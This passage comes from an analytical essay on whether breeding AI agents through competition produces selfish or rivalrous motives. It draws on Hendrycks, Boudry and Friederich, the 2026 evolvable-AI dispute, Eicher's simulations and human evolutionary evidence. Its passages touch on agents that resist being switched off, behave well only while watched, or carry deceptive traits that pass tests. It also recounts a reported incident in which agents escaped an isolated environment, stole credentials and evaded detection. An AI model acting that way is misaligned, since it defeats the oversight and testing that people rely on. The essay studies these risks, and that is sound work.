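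Ngo agreed that this was a concern but replied that timing could matter a great deal. Instructions could begin perhaps 20% of the way through training, whereas the company job comes after 99% of it. His reply implies that the order of training matters as much as its content. Researchers could test this in a small population by introducing the same instructions at different points and then having the agents choose between obeying and winning.

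### Selection by markets and by developers

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will favour selfish AIs even if nobody wants them. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that a market of competing AI agents meets all three. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught, the second company's agents have more options, so they should win more business, and other companies will copy them. Agents that are hard to switch off should also last longer than those that are easy to switch off.

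Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An agent can be selfish in this sense and have no interest in how other AIs fare. Its $\lambda$ in the earlier reward function might be zero. So even if his argument succeeds, it does not establish that AIs would want to beat one another.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions for natural selection are so minimal that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have produced many meek, obedient dogs, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. In the philosophers' view, Hendrycks uses this broad definition to show that AIs undergo natural selection, and then predicts selfishness as if the selection were blind.

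Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and feral when it has escaped that control. By this definition, AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which to develop, release and withdraw. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because developers can foresee some effects of a change, borrow features from unrelated systems, and redesign a system from scratch. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs that reproduced and competed without human supervision could pose a grave danger.

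They also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe, since some breeders have selected dogs for aggression and an army might select AIs for lethality. This matters for agents bred by competition, because a researcher who copies the winners of matches has full control over reproduction and uses it to select for winning, much as breeders of fighting dogs did. The domestication argument is a good reply to the claim that selfishness will arise whatever developers want, but it is less reassuring when the developer selects for beating rivals.

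### The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. They recommend keeping AI reproduction under complete, centralised human control, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Budapest, one of the institutes behind the paper.

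Much of the disagreement is about how secure the breeder's position is. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes an objection by Müller and colleagues that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk and fur, which do not affect how easily people can control them, while developers breed AIs for cognitive ability. They also point out that anyone can copy and modify an openly released model. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement, and attackers for offensive skill.

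Boudry answers that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Villagers produced crop varieties and dog breeds through uncoordinated choices, and their varied preferences led to many different results. He expects the same for AI, so that no single type, such as a dominance-seeking one, would prevail. This reply works if users want different things, but less well if they all reward agents for outperforming someone else's agents, as people who buy AI to trade, bid or negotiate well might.

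Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find in testing. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry accepts this but says that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia without knowing any genetics. Dogs, however, rarely had a chance to behave well only while a breeder was watching. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish agent could hide its selfishness if it understood how people select AIs, but they point out that this assumes the agent is already selfish, when the argument should explain how it became so.

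Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, shows how selection by tests can go wrong without any such hiding. He represents each model as a collection of beliefs. Each belief has a true value $v$, which may be harmful, and a signal $a$, which is how good it looks on a test. Models whose beliefs look good leave more copies. If $v$ and $a$ follow a joint normal distribution around zero with correlation $\rho$, the share of beliefs that look good but do harm starts at

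$$\frac14 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

The share of beliefs that look good but are harmful is 25% when the test is uninformative, 17% when $\rho = 0.5$, and 10% when $\rho = 0.8$. Half of all beliefs look good, so when $\rho = 0.5$ a third of those are harmful. In the simplest simulations, selection raised the harmful but good-looking share to about 35% with an uninformative test, and the share fell to zero with a perfect test. The final share depended little on how strongly the test affected reproduction.

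In a further version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive groups. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of the beliefs, 32% of the survivors looked good but did harm. The rise is smaller than it seems, because the neutral group is centred so near zero that some of its beliefs probably counted as deceptive from the start. Deception fell substantially only when Eicher combined mutation with tests that changed over time and an evaluator that improved.

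The beliefs in Eicher's simulation are numbers drawn from a distribution, and its agents are not tested against rivals, so it cannot show how often bred agents would become rivalrous. It does bear on whether a developer could breed rivalry out, because selection by the developer's tests will not separate a rivalrous agent from a merely diligent one if both score alike.

### Rivalry without a motive

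Programs can exploit one another without wanting anything. Boudry cites Tierra, a computer world that the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Ray's first program had 80 instructions. Mutation produced parasites of about 45 instructions, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' code instead. Programs this short are too simple to have attitudes to their neighbours, so calling them ruthless competitors would describe only their effect on others.

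In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry distinguishes the goals of evolved creatures, which are drives that persist across situations and come with a sense of self and an urge to survive, from the goals of AI systems, which are narrow, programmed targets. He offers as evidence chess programs, which developers have selected for strength for decades. These programs now far outplay any human, but they are no harder to control. They are a good example of great competitive skill without a general wish to compete. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it can't express such a wish outside a game. An agent that can send messages, spend money and use a shared server would be a better test.

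Boudry also argues that language models have no stake in deceiving anyone, because their future copies do not depend on whether the deception succeeds. That is mostly true of a deployed chatbot. Population-based training, however, copies the networks and reward functions of winning agents, so an agent that won matches by lying would leave more copies. His objection therefore applies least to the agents at issue here, although he would add that real drives need thousands of generations of blind selection.

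Two readers answered him by citing an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. One expected that agents would soon have goals that stay fairly stable over long periods. The other described how the agents had broken out of an isolated environment, stolen credentials and evaded detection over a weekend without human help, and argued that an AI needs only competence at its task, not malice, to act against people. Such agents do more than wait for instructions, but nothing in the second reader's account suggests they were trying to beat one another.

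### Did rivalry make humans clever?

Humans also evolved among competitors, and they can report what they want. In 1976, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that social life explains primate intelligence. The wild gorillas he had watched had plenty of food and few enemies, and spent their days eating, sleeping and playing, yet apes do well on difficult laboratory problems. He suggested that the hard problems in a gorilla's life come from dealing with other gorillas. As in chess, each has to anticipate others who are doing the same. On this account, cleverness in one animal makes cleverness more valuable to the rest, so intelligence would keep increasing.

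The biologist Richard Alexander gave group conflict a larger role, arguing that once human ancestors had largely mastered predators and food supplies, other humans became the main danger to them. In 2005, Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward developed this idea into an account of arms races between coalitions. Even in these theories, individuals rarely succeed by rivalry alone. To build a strong coalition, a person has to attract allies, keep their trust and share with them, so selection would favour cooperative motives along with competitive ones.

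In 2018, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tested such hypotheses with a model of how a female divides her energy between brain, body and reproduction as she grows. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, but it gives her skills that help her obtain more. She may need those skills to deal with nature by herself or with partners, to compete against another individual, or to compete alongside her group against another group. The model calculates the brain and body sizes that would evolve under each mixture of these challenges.

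A mixture of 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative challenges and 10% competition between groups produced brains and bodies of human size. Competition between individuals seemed unimportant. Cooperative challenges made brains smaller, apparently because individuals could rely on their partners' skills. Ecological challenges drove the increase in brain size, and culture may have contributed strongly by letting people keep learning useful skills from one another.

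These percentages describe the best-fitting mixture in one model, and a different assumption about how skill affects who wins contests might change them. The division into ecological and social challenges is also debatable. Robin Dunbar and Susanne Shultz argued in 2017 that primates live in groups largely to solve ecological problems, such as avoiding predators, so a brain that copes with group life is also a response to ecology. However, a 2017 comparison of more than 140 primate species by Alex DeCasien and colleagues found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did.

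González-Forero's later model, published in 2024, suggests caution about this way of reasoning. In it, human brains grew because their size was genetically correlated with the development of ovarian follicles, which selection favoured, and not because selection favoured larger brains directly. If that is right, even a conspicuous trait can evolve without selection favouring it directly. A motive in a bred agent could likewise spread because it came with a useful skill, as reward weights could in capture the flag.

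Brain size is also weak evidence about motives. An animal whose brain grew because food was hard to get could still care intensely about rank. If the ecological explanation is right, there is one less reason to think that competition between individuals produced human intelligence, but what humans want is still an open question.

### Status, friendship and care

The evidence on status is more direct. In a 2015 review, Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland defined status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference a person receives from others. They concluded that the desire for status is a fundamental human motive because it affects well-being and health, drives many kinds of behaviour, is more than a means to something else, and appears across cultures, ages and personalities. In an experiment that Bernardo Huberman and colleagues published in 2004, people gave up some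 expected money for a better chance of public recognition as a winner.

At least among men, those with higher status also tended to have more children. Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined 288 results from 33 non-industrial societies in 2016 and found a correlation of 0.19 between men's status and measures of their reproductive success. The link was about as strong among foragers as among farmers and herders. The correlation in other primates was 0.80. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation, but selection can act on a link that weak over thousands of generations.

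The result is about men's status, though, not their desire for it. The measures of status included hunting ability, wealth and physical strength, which could help a man raise children whether or not he cared about rank. If the desire for status had a correlation of 0.3 with achieving it, the desire would have a correlation of only about 0.06 with reproduction by this route. The study also leaves out women.

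A desire for status is not the same as a desire to see others do badly. People can gain admiration by being useful, and someone who harms everyone around him will receive little voluntary deference. Some people do care about being ahead as such. In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the smaller income. For someone with the reward function $x + \lambda\bar x$, that choice requires

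$$50 + 25\lambda > 100 + 200\lambda, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lambda < -\tfrac27 .$$

But people cared much less about having more holiday than others, so a single $\lambda$ does not describe them. A hypothetical question about salaries may measure what people think a higher rank would bring them.

Much of what people want has little to do with rank. Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary argued in 1995 that people have a basic need for lasting, caring relationships, and that they form bonds readily and resist ending them. Ahra Ko and colleagues reported in 2020 that more than 7,000 people surveyed in 27 societies rated caring for family and keeping a partner as their most important social motives, ahead of status. People may describe themselves too favorably in surveys, but parents also spend a great deal of time and money on their children.

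Humans evolved under selection on relative fitness, in which higher status went with more children, yet they did not end up caring mainly about beating others. They are therefore a counterexample to the claim that competition must produce agents with mainly competitive goals. But they are a weak guide to what happens by default in artificial populations. Human children need years of care, relatives share genes, and people meet the same neighbours repeatedly. These conditions give people reasons to value one another that agents bred in a series of duels against strangers lack.

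### Four possible results

The argument's conclusion runs together several kinds of agent that could all win matches. They would behave differently in a new setting:

| What competition produced | With no rival present | When sharing earns more than winning |
|---|---|---|
| Beating others as a final goal | Has little to do, or looks for a rival | Still tries to finish ahead |
| Beating others as a means to resources | Gathers resources | Shares |
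| Skill at beating others, without a motive to use it | Does the task it receives | Follows its instructions |
| Competitive and cooperative motives together | Seeks partners as well as resources | Shares with allies, and may still compete with outsiders |

Beating others would become a *final goal* only under the least common conditions. Agents would have to meet often in situations where they could give up points to gain a lead, and selection would have to reward the lead, as it does in pairs or very small groups. The motive would also have to survive the agents' learning. Breeders can create all these conditions, and two companies that evolve bidding agents against each other might do so by accident. But experiments with evolved rewards have not produced a clear example, partly because most of their reward functions could not represent envy.

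Scarcity is enough to make agents beat others as a means to something else. The gridworld families attacked strangers for food, even though their reward gave them nothing for a stranger's death. This changes the remedy, since agents of this kind should stop fighting once there is enough for everyone or cooperation earns them more reward.

*Skill without a motive* is most plausible for agents that play one narrow game or get a lot of other training afterwards. The language models that won more contracts after rewriting their instructions fit this description. Skill without a motive becomes less plausible as agents act for longer in more open settings, where they need some kind of stable aims to organise what they do.

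Ngo's coalition-building agents would have *mixed motives*, as humans do. Such motives should be most likely in populations whose members need partners. In Cleanup, agents learned to find other players' rewards rewarding only when they were selected partly on how their whole group did, and the capture-the-flag agents always had team-mates as well as opponents. Team competition may select for both care for one's own side and hostility to the other, as Alexander thought group conflict did in humans, so adding team-mates would not by itself make agents kind to outsiders.
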